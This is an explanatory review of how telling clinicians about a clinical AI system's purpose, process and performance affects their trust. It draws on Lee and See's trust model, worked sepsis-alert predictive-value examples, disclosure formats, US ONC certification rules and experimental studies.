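# Telling clinicians an AI system's purpose, process and performance: effects on trust, and what they leave unproven

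## What are purpose, process and performance, and what is trust in an AI system?

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give clinicians a prediction or recommendation about a patient. Some apply fixed rules, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Others use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients and the program applies it to new ones. Clinicians can rarely check how the model works, so manufacturers and hospitals describe it in a label, a training session or a note on the screen. Engineers who study how people come to trust machines sort such descriptions under three headings. Purpose is why someone built the system and for whom, process is how it works, and performance is how well it does its job. Manufacturers and hospitals hope these descriptions will lead clinicians to trust the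 system and use it. Whether that happens is a separate question from whether clinicians trust the system when it deserves trust.

In sepsis, an infection sets off inflammation throughout the body that damages the organs. It develops quickly and leaves physicians little time to start antibiotics (Smith, *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, American Medical Association). A hospital can therefore run a model in the background that turns each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, an alert interrupts the nurse. At the two children's emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the alert prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team meeting about the patient. On an adult ward at three in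 the morning, such an alert might go off for a patient who looks tired but not especially ill, and the nurse would have to decide whether to wake the doctor.

### Trust is an attitude

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on aircraft, factories, ships and cars. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) compared seven definitions of trust against five common elements: an expectation, a specific party it is about, that party's future actions, good results for the person who trusts, and risk. Only Lee and See's definition and one other had all five.

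Each element of trust is present when a nurse receives a sepsis alert. She wants the patient to survive the night, but she cannot know whether he has sepsis. If she acts on a false alarm, he may get strong antibiotics he doesn't need, and if she ignores a true one, he may die and she will have to answer for it. If she could confirm the score herself in a few seconds, she would hardly need to trust it. Lee and See therefore expect trust to matter most where the machine is too complex, or events too unpredictable, for anyone to work everything out.

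Earlier writers had disagreed about what trust is. Some called it an expectation, some a willingness to be vulnerable, and some the vulnerable position a person is in after handing something over. Lee and See organised these definitions using Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude. A nurse's intention to use an AI system is what she means to do when an alert fires, and her reliance on it is what she does.

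These distinctions matter when measuring trust. The nurse may trust the alert and intend to act on it, but not do so because the patient in the next bed has stopped breathing. A colleague may think the alert worthless but call the huddle every time because the hospital's protocol requires it. Using the number of huddles to measure trust would misjudge both of them.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, stress that trust is a human judgment, so different people can judge the same AI differently, and some of them will be mistaken. The sepsis alert catches the same share of cases whatever the nurse thinks of it. Lee and See also use the word "trustable" for automation that helps people trust it to the right degree. A machine can be trustworthy without being trustable, because very good performance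 sometimes requires algorithms that nobody on the ward could follow. Lee and See allow that a simpler, less capable machine may occasionally be the better choice.

### From trust in colleagues to trust in machines

Suppose a colleague from intensive care, rather than a computer, calls the nurse about the same patient. In the model that the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995, her trust in him depends on how she judges his ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is his skill at the task, integrity is his adherence to principles she finds acceptable, and benevolence is his goodwill towards her.

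Research on machines had arrived at a similar division a little earlier. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant and rate their trust in it on separate scales for purpose, process and performance. Changes in how well the plant ran showed up most in the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault showed up most in the process ratings, so the scales captured more than one general feeling of trust. Liao and Sundar say Lee and Moray adapted the model of ability, integrity and benevolence, but that is impossible if they mean the 1995 model, which came out three years later.

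Lee and See joined the two lines of work. They took fourteen earlier accounts of trust, published between 1953 and 1996, and assigned every element in them to performance, process or purpose. They classed ability as performance, integrity as process and benevolence as purpose. The fit is rough in places. For instance, they define predictability as part of performance but class it as process when they classify one of the older accounts.

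A machine's performance is its current and past operation, including how reliable and predictable it is and how well it can achieve the user's goals. Performance always concerns a particular task in a particular setting. For the sepsis alert, it covers the share of septic patients the alert catches, how early it catches them, and how many alarms are false.

Process is the degree to which the machine's algorithms suit the situation. A nurse who judges the alert by its process considers how the system produces alarms rather than whether each one was right. The nurse might ask whether the model uses laboratory results or only vital signs, and whose records the developers trained it on. Lee and See expect users to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem capable of doing the job.

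Purpose is the hardest to carry over from people to machines, because a sepsis model has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and McGrath and colleagues accordingly read purpose as a stand-in for what users think of the designer. The nurse might wonder whether the hospital bought the alert to treat patients sooner or to improve its compliance figures. But Lee and See formally define purpose more narrowly, as the degree to which people use the machine within the designers' intent. Purpose then depends partly on whether this patient is one the designers had in mind. The two senses can differ, because well-meaning designers may have built the alert for different patients.

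Some philosophers have objected to speaking of trust in AI at all. On many accounts, trusting people involves expectations about their motives, so a pump that breaks has not betrayed us. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argued that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reached the same conclusion after testing AI against three theories of trust. Ryan accepts that AI satisfies the rational theory, which defines trust as predicting that someone will do what is needed, but regards that as mere reliance. He argues that AI fails the affective theory because it lacks goodwill, and the normative theory because it cannot commit to a relationship. He adds that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, argued that medicine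 should aim for reliance, backed by enforceable law. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that Hatherley's conclusion depends on assuming that trust holds only between humans. They define trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control.

Experimenters still use the word "trust" because they study the clinician's attitude. A nurse's confidence in an alert affects what she does next, whether or not a philosopher would accept the alert as a proper object of trust. Lee and See's definition also doesn't require the machine to have goodwill. Some researchers treat trust in AI as trust in the people behind it. The interview study *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (2022), on machine learning in the diagnosis of rare disease, describes indirect trust in an AI's designers and users. The objection does apply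 to the term "trustworthy", which engineers use to mean roughly what Hatherley would call reliable.

### How information becomes reliance

In Lee and See's model, information about a system leads to beliefs about it, beliefs lead to trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance. Factors other than the system can interfere at every step.

Information reaches the nurse through the screen, training and other people. In a study of alarms by James Bliss and colleagues that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. This complicates efforts to improve clinicians' judgment by giving them information, because the gossip changed how people responded even though it was false.

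Lee and See distinguish three kinds of thinking that lead from belief to trust. The nurse can reason analytically from the figures she has seen. She can judge by category, trusting the alert because the hospital approved it, much as people trust an engineer because of the training and regulation behind the title. She can also respond with feeling, such as irritation after three false alarms. Lee and See hold that feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. If they are right, a leaflet full of percentages may have less effect than its writers expect. People also differ in how readily they trust anything, and this matters most at the start, when they know little about the system.

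Whether trust then becomes an intention to rely on the machine also depends on workload, the effort of using it, the risk the person sees, and above all self-confidence. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators who trusted themselves more than the automation tended to take manual control, while those low in self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. By analogy, an experienced sepsis nurse might stop using the alert after a mistake that a newcomer would tolerate.

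Someone who firmly intends to rely on a system may still not do so. Lee and See name lack of time and errors in setting up the machine as the obstacles in this last step from intention to reliance. On a ward, the obstacle may be that no doctor is free.

Relying on a machine can increase trust in it, because people who use it see how it behaves, while people who do not trust it leave it alone and learn little that could change their minds. The strength of this feedback depends on the kind of machine. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller cannot watch it work, but a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert may still find out by morning whether it was right. Trust also lags behind events. Lee and Moray modelled changes in trust with a first-order differential equation, in which a fault has its largest effect immediately and a fading effect afterwards. Their time-series model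 accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

Descriptions of a system matter a good deal at first, because users have no track record to judge it by. Psychologists had expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between partners does, from predictability through dependability to faith. In 1996, Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Faith mattered early, and operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. Similarly, a nurse on her first shift with the alert has only what people have told her about it.

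### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

More trust is not always better. Lee and See borrow the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, usually by unknowingly violating an assumption it depends on. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a failed navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. On the ward, misuse would include over-reliance, such as treating a patient for sepsis because of a wrong alert, and disuse would include under-reliance, such as silencing a correct one.

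Clinicians can also be misled when a system gives no warning. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when a warning comes, from reliance in a narrower sense, taking no action while there is no warning. A nurse who checks her patients less often because the alert has stayed quiet is relying on it, but records of her responses to alerts would not show this. Studies of monitoring suggest that this kind of reliance is more likely on a busy ward. People caught almost every failure of an automated system when monitoring it was their only task. When they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable, they missed many failures, as did experienced pilots.

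Lee and See describe how well trust matches a system's capability with three properties.

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. If two in ten alerts are correct and the nurse expects about two in ten to be correct, her trust is well calibrated.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one alert catches nine in ten cases and another catches five, and she trusts them almost equally, her resolution is poor.
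- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A nurse with high functional specificity might trust the alert's risk score and doubt the treatment it suggests. With high temporal specificity, she would trust the score less on a night when laboratory results are arriving late.

Trust that exceeds a machine's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. A general willingness to trust is distinct from both and does not necessarily make people careless. In one experiment by Indramani Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

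Lee and See therefore gave designers a rule, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also proposed that interfaces and training give users information about purpose, process and performance, which they thought could make trust more appropriate. They added that the information alone would not guarantee this, because it has to suit the ways people form trust. The proposal was a hypothesis drawn from a literature mostly about control rooms, cockpits and cars. *MDEF-AI*, an August 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, still treats appropriate reliance as the foundational concept, although *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) notes that researchers have no single agreed definition of appropriate trust.

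### The model in medicine

In *Trust in AI* (2021), Benda, Novak and colleagues applied Lee and See's model to health care, but they ran no experiment. They noted that few AI systems were in routine clinical use and that many people blamed a lack of trust. They argued that developers should aim for appropriate trust, based on the tool's purpose, its process for making recommendations and its performance in the given setting. In their version of the chain, beliefs lead to trust, then intention, then action, and context affects these stages.

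Their example for purpose is a sepsis tool for adults that clinicians use on children. Children's hearts beat faster than adults' and they breathe faster, so readings that would be alarming in an adult can be normal in a toddler. The tool may work on adults as its makers promised, but a nurse who knows only that it "detects sepsis" has no reason not to use it on a child. One sentence saying that the designers built it for adults would give her a reason.

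For performance, Benda and colleagues contrast the AUC (area under the curve) with the predictive value for a specific patient. The AUC, a common summary of a model's accuracy, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients.

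Suppose a sepsis alert catches 80% of septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On a ward where 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it fires correctly for 16 patients and falsely for 98, so about one alert in seven is right. In a unit where 200 in 1,000 have sepsis, it fires correctly for 160 and falsely for 80, so two alerts in three are right. If the model separates septic from non-septic patients equally well in both places, its AUC is the same. A nurse responding to an alert needs its predictive value, the chance that it is right, for patients like hers, and she cannot get that from the AUC.

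## What can a clinician be told under each heading?

A hospital could tell its nurses how likely an alert is to be right, which patients the system is for, whose records the developers used, and where the system tends to go wrong. Several groups have designed standard formats for this information, and researchers have asked clinicians which parts of it they want.

### Purpose

A statement of purpose names the decision the system supports, the patients and setting its developers intended it for, and the uses they warn against. The developers of INFLUENCE, a Dutch breast cancer tool, built it to estimate the risk that cancer will return or spread in patients who have already completed curative treatment. Another team used it to guide the choice of that treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate. Describing the tool as one that "predicts the recurrence of breast cancer" would have been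 accurate but would not have stopped that team, who also needed to be told not to use it to choose treatments.

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts in the Netherlands about what clinicians need to know. Both groups wanted developers to state a system's limits explicitly. One clinician's example of a helpful warning was that the model does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30. The AI experts said developers often describe these limits too vaguely. They also admitted that a developer without clinical training can hardly judge which limits are critical, so clinicians would have to help write the warnings.

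The two groups disagreed about how firmly to enforce the limits. The AI experts thought it safest to build them into the software, for instance by blocking predictions for patients outside the intended group. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. That is a good reason not to treat age as a measure of frailty, but if the developers had no patients over 70 in their data, nobody knows how well the model works for a fit 72-year-old. Pop-up warnings were a possible compromise, though several clinicians expected their colleagues to tire of them and click them away.

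Purpose also covers who built the system and why, though clinicians seem less curious about this than the theory would suggest. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys, a system then in development at Oxford. OxSys combines the trace of a baby's heartbeat during labour with other risk factors to estimate the danger to the baby. Most interviewees did not mind whether a university or a private company had made such a tool, as long as it worked, but some thought their patients might mind. None of them had used OxSys, so they had to imagine the tool when giving their views.

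### Process

Statements about process cover the data the developers trained the system on, the inputs it takes, the method that turns inputs into an output, and the reasons for a particular output.

Data comes first because it determines which patients the system can handle. Mingels and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know where the patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. They also came to value a more technical item, class balance, the number of patients in each category. One clinician immediately saw its use, asking whether a model would still suit a patient at stage N2 if the patients in its data all had N1 tumours, a stage with limited spread to the lymph nodes.

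Clinicians also treated a large dataset as a sign of a good model. Size helps, but the total can mislead when few of the patients resemble the one being treated. If a model was built on 10,000 patients and only 50 had N2 disease, a clinician has little basis for relying on it for an N2 patient.

A developer can also tell clinicians who supplied the answers an AI learned from. *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) describes a tutorial that did this for an AI that assesses the exercises of people recovering from a stroke. Fifteen stroke survivors performed an exercise ten times on each side of the body, which gave 300 samples. One therapist with five years' experience labelled each sample for range of motion, smoothness and compensation, meaning the use of the shoulder or trunk to make up for a weak arm. The model learns to reproduce that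 therapist's judgments, including any mistakes. One study participant asked about possible bias in the labels.

The tutorial then explained how the system turns its inputs into outputs. Cameras or wearable sensors estimate the positions of the patient's joints, software calculates features such as the maximum bend of the elbow, and the model maps those features to the therapist's labels. Participants asked whether the system could spot bad data by itself and what it would do if the input was slightly off. To check their understanding, the researchers had them read the inputs for a new case and guess the model's three outputs. Of the 16 participants, three guessed all three outputs correctly, nine guessed two, two guessed one and two guessed none. Most had grasped the general idea, though some still said they did not follow the statistics.

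An explanation, in the sense used here, concerns one output rather than the system as a whole. The tutorial introduced three kinds:

- A feature importance explanation shows which inputs counted most. The model might have judged that a patient was compensating mainly because of how far the shoulder moved.
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the output to flip. In the tutorial's example, the model would have found no compensation if a measure of the patient's backward lean had dropped to 0.35.
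- An example-based explanation shows the most similar past cases, along with the correct answers and what the model made of them.

The researchers motivated all three with a picture of a dog that a model had classified as a husky. The explanation showed that the model was relying on the snow in the background. A clinician who found a diagnostic system doing something similar would have good reason to ignore that output.

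Participants ranked example-based explanations as the most useful for getting to know the system. Several found counterfactuals hard to understand or could not see how to use them to check an output. For making decisions, the therapists ranked the three kinds almost equally, with 33.9% for examples, 33.9% for feature importance and 32.2% for counterfactuals, so the study gives no reason to prefer one kind for that purpose.

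### Performance

The two most familiar performance figures are sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. Both start from patients whose true condition is already known, so neither is the predictive value that a nurse needs when an alert fires.

The sepsis alert in the earlier example caught 80% of septic patients and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. Suppose a manufacturer releases a better one, with 90% sensitivity and the same 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients in the unit where 20% have sepsis, it fires correctly for 180 and falsely for 80, so about 69% of its alerts are correct. Among 1,000 on the ward where 2% have sepsis, it fires correctly for 18 and falsely for 98, so only about 16% of its alerts are correct.

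The general formula, where *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This alert fires for 90% of septic patients and 10% of the others, so the odds of sepsis are nine times higher after an alert, wherever it fires. In the first unit the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4. On the second ward they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9 to 49, so sepsis is still unlikely.

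The absence of an alert is more reassuring on the low-risk ward, where 2 of the 884 patients the system does not flag have sepsis, or about one in 440. In the high-risk unit, 20 of the 740 unflagged patients have it, or one in 37. Both nurses could accurately be told that the system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But the nurse on the ward has reason to doubt each alarm and can be somewhat reassured when there is none, while the nurse in the unit should take alarms seriously and keep checking unflagged patients.

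On the low-risk ward, raising specificity does more than raising sensitivity to make an alert believable to the person answering it. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% lifted the share of correct alerts from 14% to 16%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift it to 65%. A manufacturer's claim that a new version catches more cases may describe a real benefit to patients, even if each alert is hardly more believable than before. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, which is often not the case.

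Summary scores are even harder to use. A clinician in Mingels and colleagues' study remarked that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is not a good one if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question. The stroke tutorial used the F1-score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and reported 82% for range of motion, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation. The F1-score also depends on how common the condition is, because positive predictive value does. The sepsis alert above would score 78% in the high-risk unit and 26% on the low-risk ward.

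The participants struggled when Lee and colleagues asked what score they would require. Their answers ranged from 80% to 90%, and one did not know whether that was possible. A speech therapist said 70% to 80% might do if a therapist makes the final assessment, but a system working alone would need at least 95%.

A comparison with human agreement helped participants interpret the model's accuracy score of 77%, which could look mediocre on its own. The researchers had measured how often a second therapist agreed with the one who labelled the data, and the model did about as well. Participants also asked for information that an accuracy score doesn't provide, such as how much time the system would save and whether therapists make better decisions with it. Several wanted to try it for a while, as they would get to know a new colleague.

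Average accuracy can also hide poor results on the cases where a clinician most needs help. A system that is right 95% of the time on the easiest 80% of cases and 70% of the time on the rest is right 90% of the time overall. The stroke therapists wanted separate results for things that make assessment difficult, such as spasticity, fine finger movements and borderline cases, and wanted to know what happens when another person appears in front of the camera. In a survey reported in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024), one Swedish breast radiologist said they would trust AI on easy mammograms but much less when the breast tissue is difficult to read. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews suggested attaching a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, so that clinicians could tell when a case is unusual for the system.

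### Formats

Researchers at Google devised the model card, a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, training data and performance. Its main readers are other developers. Mark Sendak and colleagues adapted it for clinicians by combining it with the drug fact box, which shows patients a medicine's benefits and risks. They called the result Model Facts and meant it to tell clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers publishing studies of prediction models, and many journals require it. Tutorials are less standardised. Lee and colleagues built theirs from a model card, published guidelines on human-AI interaction and advice from specialists in stroke rehabilitation.

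| Format | Readers | Purpose | Process | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers | Intended uses | Characteristics of the training data | Performance figures |
| Model Facts label | Clinicians | When to use the output and when not to | Little on the training data | Table of performance and validation results |
| TRIPOD+AI checklist | Readers of research papers | Limitations and inappropriate uses | Number of patients, exclusions, class balance | Results from developing and validating the model |
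| Tutorial by Lee and colleagues | Health professionals new to the system | The clinical problem and the system's main use | Dataset, labelling, how the model learns, kinds of explanation | F1-scores and a second therapist's agreement |

Mingels and colleagues filled in the first three formats for the same model and showed them to their 16 interviewees. Interviewees liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. But they noticed that Model Facts left out the size of the dataset, the exclusions and the class balance, which were all in TRIPOD+AI. One clinician would use TRIPOD+AI for background and Model Facts for daily work. Several clinicians felt that if they were going to read something as long as the TRIPOD+AI document, they might as well read the original paper.

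The interviewees wanted a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail a click away. They also wanted plain statistical terms, such as false positives and false negatives, instead of developers' jargon. The study has some weaknesses as a comparison of formats, because everyone saw the three examples in the same order and the researchers deliberately gave each a different layout (bullet points, a table or continuous prose). An interviewee who preferred Model Facts may have preferred its layout or its content.

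### Data before code

Högberg and colleagues provide the only numbers on how much clinicians value each kind of information. In late 2021 they sent a questionnaire to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, and 47 replied. It asked how far various facts about an AI system would help them decide whether to trust its reading of a mammogram. The percentages below are the shares who answered "to a high degree" or "to a somewhat high degree":

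- how the system goes on learning after the hospital installs it: 83%
- which training data the developers used: 76.6%
- how people labelled that data: 74.5%
- what in the image led to the risk score: 74.5%
- which professions took part in the development: 68.1%
- what would have to differ in the image to change the score: 59.6%
- the underlying code or algorithms: 36.2%

Twice as many radiologists wanted to know about the data as about the code. Interviews showed a similar interest in data. A midwife who spoke to Dlugatch and colleagues wanted to know which cohort the developers had used and how large it was, and an obstetrician asked about sensitivity, specificity and the number of heartbeat traces. In the Dutch interviews, training data was a separate theme, but algorithms were not. This makes sense, since doctors can compare a description of the training patients with their own patients,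 and few could use source code. Only the highest figure doesn't fit the pattern, because most of the radiologists would like information about how systems go on learning from clinicians' decisions, and systems that do this are still rare in practice.

These percentages are limited evidence, because ticking a box for more information takes little effort and the respondents were 47 specialists in one country, most of whom had little experience with AI at the time. Högberg and colleagues suggest that the strong demand may partly reflect anxiety about a new technology. Some respondents doubted that looking into these details was their job. One compared AI to magnetic resonance imaging, whose physics few radiologists understand, and another thought nobody needed to look into such details once a regulator had approved the system. Others thought it very important to understand where the sensitivity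 and specificity figures come from.

Clinicians may also not know what they need. Mingels and colleagues interviewed AI experts partly for this reason, and found that many of the clinicians knew too little about AI to specify their requirements. In broader studies, clinicians still want some account of how AI systems work. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of patients, clinicians and the public, and one of its three themes was whether users understand a system's inputs, processes and outputs. *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues, 2025) drew on 19 papers and 14 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and included transparency among 11 measures that would help physicians decide whether to adopt AI.

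### Disclosure rules in the United States

For nearly two years, American rules have required much of this information for AI tools in hospital software, but the requirement is about to end. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Most developers seek certification because hospitals must use certified software to take part in one of Medicare's programmes.

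The HTI-1 rule introduced a certification criterion for decision support that replaced the old one on January 1, 2025, according to a timeline from ONC (2023). It requires developers to give users a set of facts called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of them for predictive tools such as a sepsis alert. They include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, how the developers validated it, how well it performs, and how they will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses particular demographic data. Developers must write all this in plain language but can put it behind a link, so a hospital could comply fully without its nurses ever seeing any of it.

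In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (December 2025), ONC proposed dropping what it called the AI "model card" requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reported that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion as it was. A letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. ONC had a point about the evidence, since the interviews and survey above recorded what clinicians say they want but did not test whether having it improves their decisions. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which left little time to demonstrate clinical utility.

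ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it removes every source attribute requirement, for both predictive tools and tools that apply published evidence. It also ends developers' duty under the same criterion to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both changes take effect on December 28, 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

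After that date, developers of predictive tools may still have obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for some products, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Legal 500 advises hospitals and doctors to review their software agreements, because much of what certification used to guarantee will now depend on what they negotiate. A hospital that wants its nurses to know whose records a sepsis model was trained on will have to require that disclosure in its contract.

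## Does telling clinicians these things raise trust, satisfaction and intended use?

ONC wanted evidence that disclosure is clinically useful. A more modest hope is that clinicians will trust an AI system more, feel more satisfied with it and be readier to use it if they know what it is for, how it works and how well it performs. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign half of a large group of nurses and doctors to read a page on a sepsis alert's purpose, process and performance, and give the other half only the alert. Both groups would then answer questions about trust, satisfaction and intention to use, and the researchers would observe what they did when the alert fired.

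Benda and colleagues did not test this, and the closest studies each have an important limitation. The study with the cleanest design recruited mostly students, while those with practising clinicians mostly asked for their opinions. Nearly all of them examine process, usually explanations of single outputs, so they provide little evidence on whether a statement of purpose or a table of error rates has any effect.

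### A randomised test with a fictitious sepsis tool

Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 292 people in Germany a mock-up of a hospital ward screen. An invented program, AI Med Predict, listed each patient's name, age, diagnosis and room beside an estimated risk of sepsis. Participants then read about one patient at high risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers varied three features of the program:

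- It either explained the risk score, by showing the patient data behind it (existing conditions, recent procedures, vital signs, laboratory values, age), or gave the score alone.
- It either recommended specific steps, such as changing a catheter, with a link to the German sepsis guideline, or made a general call for prevention.
- It either required the user's signature or did not.

Each participant was randomly assigned to see one of eight versions, which combined three features with two options each. Participants then rated their trust in the program on a five-point scale, and how much it threatened their professional identity, for example by reducing their control over clinical decisions.

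| Feature | Effect on trust | Effect on identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the score | +.508 | +.351 |
| Specific treatment advice | +.262 | −.072 (not significant) |
| Required signature | +.024 (not significant) | +.339 |

The paper labels these numbers β, which many researchers reserve for standardised effects, but their size fits unstandardised points on the five-point scale. The correlation between seeing an explanation and trusting the program was .367. Given the spread of the answers, that implies average trust of roughly 3.0 among those who saw only the score and 3.5 among those who saw the explanation, a gap of about 0.48 points. Since 3 is the neutral midpoint, the explanation moved the average participant from no opinion to halfway towards agreeing that the program deserved confidence. The 95% confidence interval for the .508 runs from .258 to .758, so the true effect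 could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times that estimate.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, so it is reasonable to credit the explanation with the difference. Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students, 8 were physicians and 6 were nursing professionals, and the typical participant was about 24 or 25. With eight physicians spread over eight versions, the study offers almost no evidence on how physicians in particular respond, a limit Ackerhans and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited students as the future users of such systems, and about three-quarters of them had at least three years of bedside experience, but students lack the longer experience that teaches clinicians which alarms to ignore.

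The researchers also excluded 16 people who failed comprehension checks on their version of the program. Such exclusions are common in these experiments, but they mean the result describes people who noticed the explanation. On a busy ward some nurses would not notice it, so the average effect would probably be smaller.

The sepsis model also did not exist. Participants learned which data the score used but not how often it was right, and with no model there was no accuracy to report. Explaining the inputs was enough to raise trust by half a point, although nobody could have assessed whether the tool was trustworthy. A developer with a poor model could have added the same explanation and might well have gained as much trust.

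The evidence that explanations increase identity threat is weaker than the evidence that they increase trust. According to the paper's conclusion, explanations make clinicians feel more threatened, perhaps because seeing what a program can do makes it look more like a rival. But participants who saw the explanation scored almost the same on threat as those who did not (the correlation was .034). The .351 comes from a model that holds trust constant, so it compares people who trusted the program equally. In a simpler analysis that set the other two features aside, explanation raised threat by .138 directly and lowered it by .073 through greater trust. Neither the direct effect nor the total of .065 was statistically significant. Threat scores were also low, averaging 1.9 out of 5. There is better evidence that the signature makes clinicians feel threatened, since it raised threat by about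 a third of a point and did not raise trust.

The specific treatment advice contained no information about the program, yet it raised trust about half as much as the explanation did. Participants may have found a program with concrete advice more helpful. So if trust rises after a hospital adds a description to a system, that doesn't prove clinicians learned anything about the system from the description.

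### Ten studies of explanations

For their systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and kept the ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five studies reported an increase, three found no effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation.

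| Clinicians | Task | What the researchers recorded | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians, Taiwan | Medical images | Survey comparing intention to use AI with and without explanations | Higher |
| 86 radiographers, UK | Radiographic images | Self-rating on a 10-point scale | Higher |
| 31 pathologists and other pathology professionals | Pathology images | Self-rating on a 7-point scale, interviews | Higher |
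| 10 physicians, India | Brain tumour scans | Survey on a 5-point scale | Higher |
| Clinicians in Spain, number unclear | Antibiotic resistance | Their own reports | Higher |
| 223 physicians, US and Canada | X-rays | Self-rating on a 7-point scale | No effect |
| 13 physicians, Italy | Knee images | Confidence on a 6-point scale | No effect |
| 2 physicians, US | Breast cancer prediction | Score combining impression and confidence | No effect |
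| 41 physicians and pharmacists, UK | Chemotherapy | Self-rating on a 5-point scale, interviews | Varied |
| 24 physicians and pharmacists, UK | Cancer prescribing | Interviews | Varied |

The count of five positive studies to three null ones slightly favors explanations, but it gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 223. The largest null study, with 223 participants, was nearly as large as the largest positive one, with 295, but the other two null studies had only 15 physicians between them. One of those two used radiologists' confidence in their answers as a proxy for trust, which is questionable because a radiologist can be sure of a diagnosis without trusting the software.

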